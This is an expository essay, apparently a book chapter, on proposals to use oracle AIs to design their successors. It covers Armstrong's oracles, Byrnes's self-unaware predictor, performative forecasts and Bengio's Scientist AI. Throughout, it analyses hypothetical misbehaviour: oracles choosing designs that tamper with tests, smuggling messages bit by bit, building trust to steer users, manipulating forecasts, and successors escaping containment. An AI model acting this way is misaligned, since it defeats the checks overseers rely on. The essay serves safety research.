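Suppose engineers ask the low-bandwidth oracle to choose a design for its successor from 1,024 options. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, its choice conveys 10 bits of information. A design that takes up 10,000 bytes, about the size of a short program, contains 80,000 bits. The oracle can choose among existing designs, but it can't supply a new one. At 10 bits a week, spelling out the short program would take more than 150 years.

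Using several oracles does not solve this. Armstrong and O'Rourke considered a team that trusts no message longer than five bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten. The team could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if the team can check the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If the team can check only the complete answer, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message. Code can usually be checked only when complete, because five or ten bits of a program do nothing by themselves.

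Even 10 bits might be enough to cause harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke set the rule that no answer on the list should lead to the oracle's escape. They don't discuss successors, but it follows from their model that when the answers are AI designs, every design on the list must also be safe to build and run.

Suppose one of the 1,024 designs has a hidden flaw that would make the finished system tamper with its test and report a perfect score. Engineers choosing at random would build that design about 0.1% of the time. An oracle that could recognise the flaw would choose that design every time, because it would get the best score. A longer list would contain more good designs for the oracle to find, but the engineers would have more designs to check.

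The counterfactual oracle has no limit on the length of its answers, so it could supply a complete design, but scoring that design is a problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if someone actually tests the treatment after an erasure. By the same reasoning, if people ask for the design that performs best, an automatic system has to build and test the successor after an erasure, without anyone having read the design. This requirement is also an inference from their rules.

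Asking an oracle to design its successor seriously weakens the safety argument. A program can score a share-price forecast by comparing two numbers, but to score a successor it has to run a new and possibly very capable AI, which may be able to interfere with the test. The reward rule was meant to remove the incentive to escape by giving the oracle no reward when people read its answer. However, the oracle is still rewarded when nobody reads the answer, which is when the test runs the successor. If a successor could break out of the test and set the oracle's reward, the oracle would gain the most by designing one that does. The test machine would need to be at least as secure as the box around the oracle, and it would have to hold a more capable system.

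Unlike Armstrong's deceptive tool, the counterfactual oracle gains nothing by making a bad design look attractive to a reviewer, provided the test machine is secure. But the oracle also gains nothing by removing a fault that the test doesn't measure, so the reviewer still has to look for such faults.

The oracle also needs many requests to learn. With a 1% erasure rate, it takes 5,000 requests on average to get 50 scored designs for training. A 10% rate would cut that to 500 requests, but people would lose one answer in ten, and a larger share of their requests would end with a test machine running an AI whose design no one has read.

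### The 2019 contest

In a forum post called *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful information out of these two oracles without increasing the risk. Entrants had to say how long each episode would last and how the oracle would earn its reward by the end of it. Many of the questions were about AI research.

Wei Dai won the prize for the counterfactual oracle. In one of his entries, the oracle would predict the best future posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI do what people intend. After an erasure, researchers would carry on as usual, and a program would compare the predicted posts with the ones readers later rated most highly. Dai thought this could speed up safety research considerably, with little risk, because the oracle would only show people what they would have written themselves.

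In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong wrote that the best questions for this oracle were ones that sped up difficult human work in this way. The same method could produce a design for a successor if the oracle predicted the design that a team of engineers would finish in two years. Scoring the answer would not require running an AI whose design nobody had read. The successor would be no better than what the engineers could have designed without help, but they would have it two years earlier.

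One commenter asked what would happen if another AI had written some of the predicted posts to manipulate readers. Dai suggested predicting the posts on a safety team's private forum instead. An entrant called cousin_it showed that the problem was much more general. An oracle might predict a message that people will write a week from now, and that message might include another oracle's prediction about the week after. A chain of such predictions could carry a message back from an unsafe AI that does not appear for many years. The oracles would be working correctly, because they would only be reporting what that future would contain.

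Armstrong gave cousin_it $150 for this objection, which came with a partial remedy. After an erasure, people could stop using oracles for as long as the prediction covers, so that no message could travel back more than one step. That breaks the chain but does not help if an unsafe AI appears within the period of a single prediction. Another commenter noted that the future AI would have to be willing to sacrifice something in its own world to influence a different one, where no erasure had occurred. This makes the danger less certain, but it is still a reason to keep the predictions short. A two-year forecast of AI designs would be especially dangerous, because people would be trying to build more capable AI during those two years.

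William_S shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle with Dai, whose idea was about detecting crime. William_S wanted the oracle to criticise plans for building safe AI. Researchers would list possible problems with a plan, and the oracle would pick the one most worth thinking about. They would spend the same fixed time on that problem and on another chosen at random, then reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. This seems the best fit between these oracles and AI design. People write the plan and the list of problems, and if the oracle chooses badly, they waste some time. A similar entry asked the oracle to identify the paragraph of a safety proposal that most deserved further work. Its author admitted that the reward would favour apparent insight over actual insight.

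A few entries did involve scoring an unread answer by building or running it. One was a request for advice on making a faster processor, which people would try to build after an erasure. Another was a request for a program that plays a game, and the scoring system would play it against an existing program. A third was for a program that could estimate in one minute how well a machine-learning system would perform after a month of training. These tests are narrow, and any answer that runs does so in a closed setting. Other entries were requests for mathematical proofs, which a proof checker can score without running anything.

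One entrant asked for a program that would predict how long mice with cancer would live under different treatments. The entrant based the score partly on length, favoring shorter programs, to stop the oracle from submitting a copy of itself. A limit on length would also help if an oracle were asked to design its successor, but it would rule out large neural networks, because their billions of parameters count as part of the answer.

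Another entry proposed giving an oracle the plans of an oracle, "perhaps itself", and asking it for a question that would make that oracle behave badly. The scoring system would try the question on an isolated copy and give a reward of +1 if the copy behaved badly and −1 if it didn't. The entrant imagined a simple, well-tested oracle finding faults in a more powerful one. The testers would need a reliable definition of bad behaviour, but they wouldn't have to trust the oracle's opinion of the design.

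A less convincing entry relied entirely on such an opinion. It asked the low-bandwidth oracle whether to release an AI that its makers already believed was safe. A commenter replied that there was no obvious way to reward the oracle for judging this correctly. The makers could release the AI and see how it behaved during the episode, but a dangerous AI might behave well for that long, and the oracle's one-word answer would then have settled the most important decision in the project.

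### Whether training would produce such an oracle

All these proposals assume that the oracle tries to maximise exactly the reward its designers specified. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who received $50 for his entry, doubted that training would reliably produce such a system. He proposed that when the oracle's answer was erased unread, a person would answer the question, using the oracle's help on smaller questions. The oracle's reward would depend on how closely its erased answer matched the person's. But he warned that a trained system would probably not optimise only for the cases where its answer goes unread.

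Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, received $50 for criticising the entry. He objected to the common argument that a system won't manipulate people because manipulation doesn't earn reward. He asked which systems a training method would select. An oracle that cares only about its own reward and one that cares equally about the rewards of its copies might give the same answers throughout training, in which case testing their answers would not show which one the developers had built.

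This difference might never matter for most questions, but it matters a great deal when the question is about a successor, because the successor may be a later copy of the oracle with more freedom and a larger reward. An oracle that cares about its copies then has a direct reason to shape the answer, and neither the erasure rule nor the length of the list removes that reason.

### When yes-or-no answers add up

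Even an oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no" can convey a message of any length if people ask it enough questions. Any plan or program can be written as a string of ones and zeros, so someone who wants a program for taking over the world could ask whether its first bit is a 1, then ask about the second bit, and so on. A 10,000-byte program would take 80,000 questions. A script could ask them all in a day if the oracle answered each within a second.

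Most users would never ask such questions, and an operator could refuse to allow them. But the oracle might not need them. If it cared about the long run, it could answer honestly for years to gain people's trust, then use an occasional answer to steer them towards a plan of its own. Each decision would look sensible to the users. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accepts that every answer gives the oracle another chance to pass on a hidden message. It suggests resetting the oracle after each run, which makes some kinds of long-term plan harder.

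Armstrong and O'Rourke's conditions deal with this better than the yes-or-no limit does. If the oracle optimizes only for the current answer, it gains nothing by spending years building trust. And if people must check and reward each answer before asking the next question, they can't ask for a program bit by bit, because nobody can tell whether the first bit is right until the program is complete. These conditions block the malicious user and the patient oracle, but they also prevent an honest engineer from getting a new design this way.

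## Byrnes's predictor without a concept of itself

Armstrong and O'Rorke arranged the reward so that an oracle would gain nothing by influencing its readers. In 2019 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried instead to keep the oracle from knowing that it exists and that its answers have readers. His forum post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns a model of the world by predicting hidden pieces of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. The model may include computers, AI projects and even a news story about the system, but it doesn't label anything as the system itself.

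Byrnes called the post preliminary brainstorming, and he revised its main idea considerably over the next two years.

### Questions in the third person

Ordinary instructions don't work on a system that can't recognize that someone is talking to it, so Byrnes proposed simple interface code that searches the world-model for the least improbable scenario in which a problem gets solved. If the problem were discovering a cure for cancer within ten years, the output might describe a university scientist who combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y. People would then combine X and Y themselves.

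Suppose this works, and newspapers report that an oracle on a supercomputer in Mexico has found a cure for cancer. The system reads the news and adds that oracle to its world model as one more object. If people then ask about Alzheimer's disease, the least improbable scenario may be that the scientists in Mexico consult their oracle again. The answer would then depend on the system's third-person guess about what that oracle would say. Byrnes thought the system was very unlikely to wrongly model the oracle as manipulative. As a precaution, he suggested asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

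He proposed handling self-improvement the same way. People would show the system a description of itself, or a video of itself doing a calculation, and ask how scientists might improve this type of system. The system would forecast human research, and engineers could read the forecast and carry it out. People could also ask for help in designing a safe agent. The essayist Gwern had argued that tools would lose out to systems that improve themselves. Byrnes replied that improvement with a person in the loop would be slower but probably good enough.

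Byrnes argued that the system would be safe because manipulation needs a plan of the form "if I say this, people will do that". A system with no "I" in its model can't form such a plan, and it can't value its own survival either. It could still leave out something important. For example, the most likely scenario in which cancer disappears might be that a plague kills everyone, and the output might not mention the plague. Byrnes wanted people to check how probable each scenario was and to ask follow-up questions. He thought the answers might be wrong but would not be manipulative.

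This would make the reviewer's job much easier, because a blueprint for a successor might contain mistakes but not deliberate traps. The successor would still need its own check. Scientists trying to build a better predictor might well give it a concept of itself, and an accurate forecast of their work would include that feature. Byrnes hoped engineers could rigorously verify that a system had no self-concept. They might mark some variables as knowledge about the world and others as knowledge about the system, then prove that the two never mix.

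### Can anyone build it?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that such an oracle would probably avoid the dangers of an agent. He doubted that anyone knew how to build one. Byrnes had given three examples of systems that would lack a self-concept:

- Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and that no real computer can run;
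- a far more capable descendant of the language model GPT-2;
- a program modelled on the human neocortex.

Shah thought the second and third could easily learn about themselves, and he pointed out that the third sounded like a description of people. If a system affects the world, knowing this often helps it predict the world. He saw no way to tell in advance whether a given system would end up with a self-concept.

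Byrnes then withdrew the first example as well. Solomonoff induction selects a program that predicts the data, and it isn't obvious that the selected program would lack a concept of itself.

Shah's objection is especially a problem for a self-improvement loop. If self-knowledge improves prediction, engineers who choose each successor for its accuracy will tend to choose systems that have self-knowledge, and would need a separate test to exclude those systems. Byrnes's idea of marking variables might work for a program that people wrote line by line, but a neural network consists of billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody has labelled.

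Another commenter argued that dangerous behaviour doesn't require self-knowledge, because evolution has none and has still produced organisms that preserve themselves and gather resources. Byrnes answered by distinguishing two kinds of optimisation. Bacteria find a useful change by chance and then repeat it, whereas people can plan a useful action before anyone has tried it. He thought only planning through the real world was unusually dangerous, and that a system without a self-concept couldn't do it.

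The discussion then turned to selection among projects. If some oracles happen to make predictions that help their projects survive, older projects will tend to have that bias, and new ones may copy it. Byrnes compared this to engineers carrying over the features they like from one camera to the next, which worries nobody. Unlike a camera, though, an oracle can advise its makers on the next model. If its errors happened to favour designs like its own, they could spread through later versions without the oracle planning it.

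One commenter questioned whether self-knowledge was the right target, arguing that a system is dangerous if it chooses its outputs by their predicted consequences. It could store the fact that it runs on a particular computer and remain harmless, provided that it didn't use this fact to choose its outputs. The commenter also expected that soon after anyone built such a powerful world-model, someone would use it to build an agent.

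### Byrnes's second thoughts

In August 2019 Byrnes described how a system trained only to predict might start to influence events. In the example from *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, engineers ask the system to name a promising, under-explored material for solar cells, then immediately train it on journal articles about the material it names. Suppose articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear. A system that scores an answer partly by how plausible the following text looks may answer "hematite", because it rates the hematite articles as more plausible. That rating isn't evidence that hematite is the most promising material, which is what the engineers wanted to know.

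The same thing could happen if they asked for a promising AI design and trained the system on the results. It might favour designs whose results were easy to predict.

A commenter called interstice objected that this would be a reasoning error. If the system expects articles about pyrite after the answer "pyrite", the strangeness of those articles is no reason to doubt the answer. Interstice also pointed out that gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network to better predict the text that actually comes next. It doesn't reward a bad guess now for making later guesses easier. Byrnes accepted the logic but thought that a system relying on rules of thumb could still make the error, as people do.

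In the same discussion, Byrnes conceded much of Shah's point. He now thought that a system with broad knowledge of the world and some information about its own thinking would naturally work out that it was an AI and guess how people use AIs. He still liked the idea of keeping the world-model separate from such information, but he had not found a way to define the separation precisely.

By June 2021, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes wrote that using the term "self-awareness" had been his first and biggest mistake. He now wanted to exclude "4th-wall-breaking" processing, in which a step of the calculation happens because of its anticipated effects on the outside world. Engineers could train a predictor to predict a record of its own internal activity. It would then be self-aware in a sense, but it might still treat the record as one more thing to predict and not try to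 influence it.

This version is easier to reconcile with how language models have turned out. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI. It named the author as "Sophia" when prompted at the beginning of the article, but as "an AI writer" when prompted at the end. They took this as a sign that the model had come to treat its own text as the work of an AI, though they warned that its developers' later training might have biased it towards such answers. The result doesn't show that the model recognised itself, since "an AI wrote this" is a third-person belief. But developers train today's chatbots to answer as AI assistants, so these chatbots don't meet Byrnes's original condition. That doesn't settle whether they choose answers for their effects on the world, which is much harder to test.

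Byrnes found some reason for optimism in how language models learn. They guess the next word of texts that people have already written. No guess can change those texts, so this training never rewards a guess for its influence. Byrnes called this kind of learning "postdiction", as opposed to prediction.

The protection weakens when people act on the predictions and the results get back into the training data. Byrnes imagined investors who secretly watch a system's predictions about share prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Its predictions of rises therefore come true more often than its predictions of falls, and it gradually stops predicting falls, even though nobody designed it to push prices up. One of his remedies was to give the system data on what people had done with its predictions, so that it could learn why the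 price had risen. A laboratory could create a similar bias by giving extra money and staff to the AI designs that its model rated highly and then training the next model on the results.

Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that training might produce a system with goals in the outside world, even without rewarding such goals, because that system might be the simplest one that did well in training. Byrnes suspected that a predictor unable to plan in the real world would be simpler still, but he wasn't certain. By then he also believed that prediction alone would probably not lead to general intelligence. He expected the predictor to be one part of an agent trained with rewards, so proving that part safe would do very little to show that the whole agent was safe.

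### Two accurate forecasts of one design

Some questions have more than one accurate answer because the answer affects the outcome. Suppose a laboratory asks an oracle how likely a new AI design is to succeed, and funds the design if the forecast is at least 50%. The design has a 70% chance of success with funding and a 10% chance without it. If the oracle forecasts 70%, the laboratory funds the design and the forecast is accurate. If it forecasts 10%, the laboratory drops the design, and that forecast is accurate too. Both are self-confirming predictions, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

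A scoring rule does favor some forecasts over others, although probably not in the way the laboratory would like. One common rule, the quadratic score, is twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

| Forecast of success | Does the laboratory fund it? | Real chance of success | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 10% | 0.82 |
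| 40% | No | 10% | 0.64 |
| 60% | Yes | 70% | 0.56 |
| 70% | Yes | 70% | 0.58 |

The forecast of 10% scores highest, and it stops a design that would have had a 70% chance of working. An accurate forecast scores better the closer it is to 0% or 100%, so the funded design would need more than a 90% chance of success to beat the forecast of 10%. An oracle that maximised its score would therefore steer the laboratory away from most risky designs, even with no opinion about what the laboratory ought to build.

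The standard theory of scoring rules excludes such cases. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy states the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) dropped this assumption for yes-or-no forecasts. He found that rules that normally reward honesty can reward manipulation, and he designed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model where users can also run audits.

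In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that, for every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect outcomes, there are situations with exactly one accurate forecast in which some other forecast scores higher. They also showed that if the real probabilities respond smoothly to the forecast, and the response is random in a suitable sense, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

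The size of the error is easy to work out for the quadratic score. Let *p* be the best-scoring forecast of success, *q* the real chance of success once people have read it, and *a* the rate at which *q* rises with *p*. If *p* lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the slope of the average score to zero gives

```
p − q = a × (p − 0.5)
```

Suppose that each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of success by 0.2 points, and that 70% is the only accurate forecast. The best-scoring forecast is about 77%, although the real chance would be 71%. The oracle exaggerates because a more extreme forecast makes the result a little easier to predict.

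For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make this error as small as anyone wants, provided there is a known limit on how strongly events respond to the forecast. The rules are impractical because the stakes vary enormously. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two thirds and only a few cents near one half. If there are several accurate forecasts, these rules also favour either the highest or the lowest of them. With three or more possible outcomes, such as success, partial success and failure, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. (The theorems about the size of the error assume a gradual response, so they don't cover the laboratory's sudden switch at 50%.)

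They had more hope for a change in training. At each step, the training method treats the real probabilities as fixed and moves the forecast towards them, without rewarding the oracle for changing them. In the funding example, if the oracle starts at 60%, the real chance is 70%, so its forecast moves to 70% and stays there. If it starts at 40%, its forecast moves to 10%. Both end points are accurate, and the oracle doesn't choose between them based on which is easier to predict. But its initial guess determines whether the laboratory funds the design.

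The laboratory might do better to ask for two forecasts, one with funding and one without, but it can check only one. An oracle that maximises its score could falsely forecast 10% for both. The laboratory would then drop the design, the no-funding forecast would score 0.82, and nobody would discover that the other forecast was wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier work in which the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. For AI designs, this would mean occasionally building one that the oracle had advised against.

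### Who wrote the predicted research?

When Byrnes suggested asking how scientists might improve an oracle, he assumed that people would produce the predicted research. Hubinger and colleagues examined what happens if they don't. They treated a language model as a predictor of documents, which takes a prompt as part of an existing text and outputs the likely continuation. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the task of making AI do what people intend), it wrote that there was no single solution, as an article with that title probably would. When they labelled the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution.

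A prompt that describes better research may therefore produce better text, but it also changes the likely author. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. Similarly, if a prompt describes somebody solving a very hard research problem next year, the most likely author of the solution may be a powerful AI that wrote it to manipulate its readers. The predictor would then try to reproduce that text.

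This can happen even if the predictor has no bad intentions and is less capable than the AI it imitates. Hubinger and colleagues compared it to a human researcher who tries hard to do exactly what a malicious superintelligence would do, and that researcher's advice would be unsafe to follow.

The same predictor becomes more likely to imitate a dangerous AI when engineers ask for a more impressive design, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a dangerous AI already exists and would produce whatever document the prompt describes. If people would otherwise have a 10% chance of producing the document, then, given that the document exists, the probability that the AI wrote it is about 1%. That probability rises to 9% if people have only a 1% chance of producing the document, and to 91% if they have a 1 in 10,000 chance.

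Hubinger and colleagues considered several conditions that people could add to the question:

- **A short period.** This leaves less time for anyone to build a dangerous AI, but it also makes a human breakthrough less likely.
- **A disaster that slows AI.** The prompt could describe a world in which chip factories have burned down, or even one in which enough safety researchers survive a nuclear war to carry on working. This makes future AIs less likely. It doesn't help if the predictor suspects that a dangerous AI already exists and has faked the evidence in the prompt.
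- **The past.** Engineers could train the predictor only on older data and ask about the time up to the present, when dangerous AI was less likely. They would lose recent data and any research that depends on it.
- **Safer AI.** The prompt could say that all the leading laboratories have adopted a safe way of building AI. But someone has to know what to put in the prompt, and if people already had such a method they could simply use it.
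- **No text by AI.** Engineers could remove everything that AI systems wrote from the training data, in the hope that the model would never predict an AI author. They would have to find nearly all of it, and a powerful AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.

All these conditions share the weakness that a prompt can only describe evidence. Including a news report that no powerful AI exists can't make the predictor believe the report.

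The conditions also suit safety research better than designing a successor. Researchers might make progress on alignment theory in a world without advanced chips, but they would struggle to build and test a better AI there. Byrnes's own precaution, asking about people who have no AI oracle, has a similar drawback if those people are trying to improve one.

If engineers feed one predicted year of research back into the predictor and ask for the next, they describe a world in which a year's work appeared overnight. That world is less plausible than the one in the original request, so an AI becomes a more likely author of the research. Hubinger and colleagues therefore preferred to split a problem into modest pieces and ask about each one separately. Even then, small risks in separate answers can add up, as they do over the rounds of Karnofsky's loop. A self-improvement loop can't be split into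 parallel questions this way, because each round needs the result of the one before.

Hubinger and colleagues also returned to self-confirming predictions. People could ask the model to predict a world in which they ignored its output because of a randomly drawn number, much as in Armstrong's counterfactual oracle. But other AIs in that world might predict the model's output, and people might act on those predictions. They concluded that the predicted world probably had to contain no powerful AI.

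They would have liked a predictor that never takes the effects of its own predictions into account, which is close to what Byrnes had wanted. They didn't know whether training would produce one. In historical data, the model's own predictions have never changed an outcome, so training doesn't reward it for considering such effects. But training doesn't teach it to ignore them either, because the data contain no case in which its predictions should have changed an outcome and did not.

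Even with careful conditions, they expected the method to stop being safe once people asked for work that no human group could plausibly produce. Below that limit, they advised people not to ask for more than the model could deliver, because that adds risk without improving the answer. People could try less and less plausible prompts and stop when the answers no longer got better.

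## Bengio's Scientist AI as a designer of safer systems

Hubinger and colleagues wanted a predictor that ignores the effects of its own predictions, but they didn't know whether training would produce one. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has proposed a kind of training meant to give a predictor no incentive to choose its predictions for their effects. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the resulting system Scientist AI, an oracle that takes a question and a possible answer and outputs the probability that the answer is true.

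Bengio and his co-authors want to use their oracle for design advice, which most earlier proposals treated as a hazard to avoid or contain. Among other things, they want it to help people find out how to build a safe superintelligence, an AI more capable than humans.

### Theories first, answers second

Scientist AI has two parts. The first is a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data. Each theory is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, about what causes what. The world model keeps many theories at once and weights them by Bayes' rule:

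```
weight of a theory  ∝  prior weight × probability of the data under the theory
```

The prior gives shorter theories more weight, and each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight. A theory that fits the data as well as a rival but is 10 bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the rival's weight.

The second part is an inference machine, a neural network that answers questions by approximating the weighted average of what the theories predict. Calculating the average exactly would require adding up every theory and every circumstance the question leaves out, which no computer could do. The network can train on examples that the world model generates, so it doesn't depend entirely on real data. Bengio and colleagues compare this to programs that mastered Go by training on games generated from its rules, but nobody has reliable rules for how a superintelligence would behave.

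The system also separates what people say from what is true. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the data, the world model records that somebody wrote it, and treats its truth as one possible cause of the writing, along with the writer's motives. People could therefore ask Scientist AI whether a design is in fact safe, whereas a language model asked the same question may predict what an engineer would say.

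In 2025 this was a research plan. The methods for generating weighted theories had worked only in narrow fields, with theories short enough for small networks to write.

### Keeping goals out

According to Bengio and colleagues, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, and its only action is to report a probability. Several features are meant to stop it from acquiring goals:

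- Training uses a fixed body of data and changes only the network's internal numbers. The system never earns a reward for what happened after people read an answer.
- Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the prior weights. A perfectly trained system has no freedom to pick an answer for its effects.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- People can ask it to suppose that its answer will have no influence on the world, much as in Armstrong's counterfactual oracle.

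Questions about the AI's own design make two of these features harder to maintain. A hidden agent might work out its situation from clues in a question, so the paper recommends that questions omit any reference to the AI. This is impossible when the question is how to improve the AI. The fallback is to tell the system to suppose it is cut off from the world.

The rule that a question has one correct answer fails if the question supposes something impossible. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, and here both are zero, so any answer would satisfy the training objective. Very improbable suppositions cause similar trouble, and the paper's remedy is to reject them. But an engineer who asks "suppose we had a superintelligence that always obeyed us, what would it do?" may not know whether such a system is possible, and may be asking in order to find out.

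The paper also considers how agency might arise unintentionally. A system that aimed for long-run accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. A theory might also fit the data while containing a hidden agenda. Bengio and his co-authors think a hidden agenda is unlikely, because it would take extra bits to encode and because plotting would use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions, but they say this threat needs more research. Their argument is strongest against an agenda that contributes nothing to prediction, and weaker if a theory predicts the data well partly because it contains a scheming agent.

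### Helping to build a superintelligence

The paper proposes three uses for Scientist AI: speeding up science in general, acting as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AIs, and helping researchers build smarter AI more safely. For the third use, human scientists would ask it whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe and, if so, how.

The successor may therefore be an agent rather than an oracle. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a good starting point for a safer agent would be a Scientist AI turned into one, with its guardrails attached. People would still build the agent, using the oracle for theories, experiments and estimates of risk. They could also use it to suggest changes to an agent during training and to devise stress tests for it.

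An untrusted agent could also do much of this work, but it might propose code with a back door that no reviewer could find. The authors see trust in the adviser as the crucial advantage of their approach. Their reason for building a superintelligent agent at all is that people might need one to defend themselves against a rogue system built by someone else. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, describes this part of its work more modestly on its recruitment page, as advancing "the understanding of AI risks and how to avoid them".

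The research would run in a cycle. The world model lists competing theories, a second network proposes experiments that should tell them apart, people run the experiments, and the results change the weights. For example, there might be two equally likely theories about why a training method produces deceptive systems. If both give an experiment a 90% chance of success, its result won't help show which is right. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the result provides about 0.53 bits of information on average, a little over half of the one bit needed to settle the question. Another copy of Scientist AI would screen the proposals for danger, which matters a great deal when the experiment is to build a new AI.

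### Would this design do harm?

A reviewer with a finished design wants to know how likely the design is to cause harm. The theories may disagree about this, and the correct one may have little weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the theories to a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A vote could go against that person, so the safe course is to exclude members whose views the data have made implausible and then listen to the most pessimistic member who remains.

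Suppose three theories remain, and the reviewer accepts a design only if its probability of harm is at most 0.1.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 |
| Average | | | 0.081 |

The average probability of harm is 0.081, so a reviewer who uses the average accepts the design. Under theory C the probability is 0.6, so a reviewer who uses the most pessimistic theory rejects it.

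Whether C counts depends on α, a number between 0 and 1 that the reviewer sets in advance. The reviewer ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones. For C, that combined weight is 1, so the reviewer keeps C only if α is 0.1 or less. If α is 0.2, B is the most pessimistic theory left, and the design passes with a harm probability of 0.05.

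Bengio and colleagues proved what a small α buys. Let δ be the chance of failure that the reviewer can tolerate. If

```
α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)
```

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the most pessimistic theory in play never understates the true probability of harm. This holds for every design the reviewer asks about and however much data arrives, which is very useful for a self-improvement loop. It does require the true theory to be on the list from the start.

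Suppose each of the three theories had a prior weight of one third. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.017, so the reviewer still considers theory C and rejects the design. If α is 0.2, the reviewer approves the design, but the guarantee holds with a probability of less than 40%.

Realistic theories require a much smaller α. If a theory's prior weight halves with every bit of its length, a true theory only 20 bits long starts with a weight of about one in a million. For 95% confidence, α then has to be below one in 20 million, so low that almost any strange theory that predicts disaster can block a design.

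The paper has a simpler rule for data that are independent samples from an unchanging process. The reviewer multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm. In the table that theory is C, so the answer is again 0.6. The rule's guarantee holds only after enough data, and the proof doesn't establish how much is enough. A series of increasingly capable AI designs also doesn't meet the assumption of an unchanging process.

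### What caution costs

Suppose the reviewer sees 100 designs with the figures in the table, and the weights are accurate. C is wrong about roughly 90 of them, which are within the limit. A reviewer who follows the most pessimistic theory refuses all 100. One who follows the average accepts all 100, and about eight then cause harm, including six of the ten that C was right about. Giving up 90 good designs to avoid eight failures isn't worthwhile if a failure means a wasted week, but it clearly is if a failure means a catastrophe. The theories may also be about AI in general, in which case C is right about all 100 designs or none of them, and the average doesn't show the 10% chance of about 60 failures.

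Experiments can reduce this drawback. If the design does harm in a contained test with the same probability as in real use, passing the test once cuts C's weight from 10% to about 4%, and a third pass brings it below 1%. With α just under 0.017, C is then excluded and the reviewer can accept the design. But passing tests would not count against a fourth theory under which the design behaves well in every test and badly afterwards.

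Bengio and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which a system tampers with the record of harm. Until tampering first succeeds, the theory that a variable tracks harm makes the same predictions as the theory that it tracks recorded harm. A small α keeps both theories under consideration. If tampering counts as harm, the guardrail can then try to block the first attempt.

Bengio and his coauthors used a simulated gambling game to measure how much caution reduces earnings. A player chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns and learns which features of a machine lead to high payouts. A payout above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the game, so the best choices are also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost everything, and the player rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and players often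 died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail based on averaging, sometimes earning less with more deaths and sometimes earning more with fewer. With high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of choices that had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion.

A limit of 0.1 led to many deaths even when the guardrail used the true theory. If every choice carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is 93%. Risks build up in the same way over the rounds of Karnofsky's loop. To keep the total risk at 10% over 25 rounds, a reviewer would need a limit of about 0.4% per design, and would refuse many more designs as a result.

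### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025, as reported in TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. It began with about $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, who had argued with Karnofsky about the planning tool 14 years earlier.

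In July 2026 LawZero announced a formal safety case for the oracle in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the full argument. Byrnes had hoped to make a predictor safe by giving it no concept of itself, but this predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers. The safety case rests on "consequence invariance", the requirement that training never favour one version of the predictor over another because of what happens when people use it.

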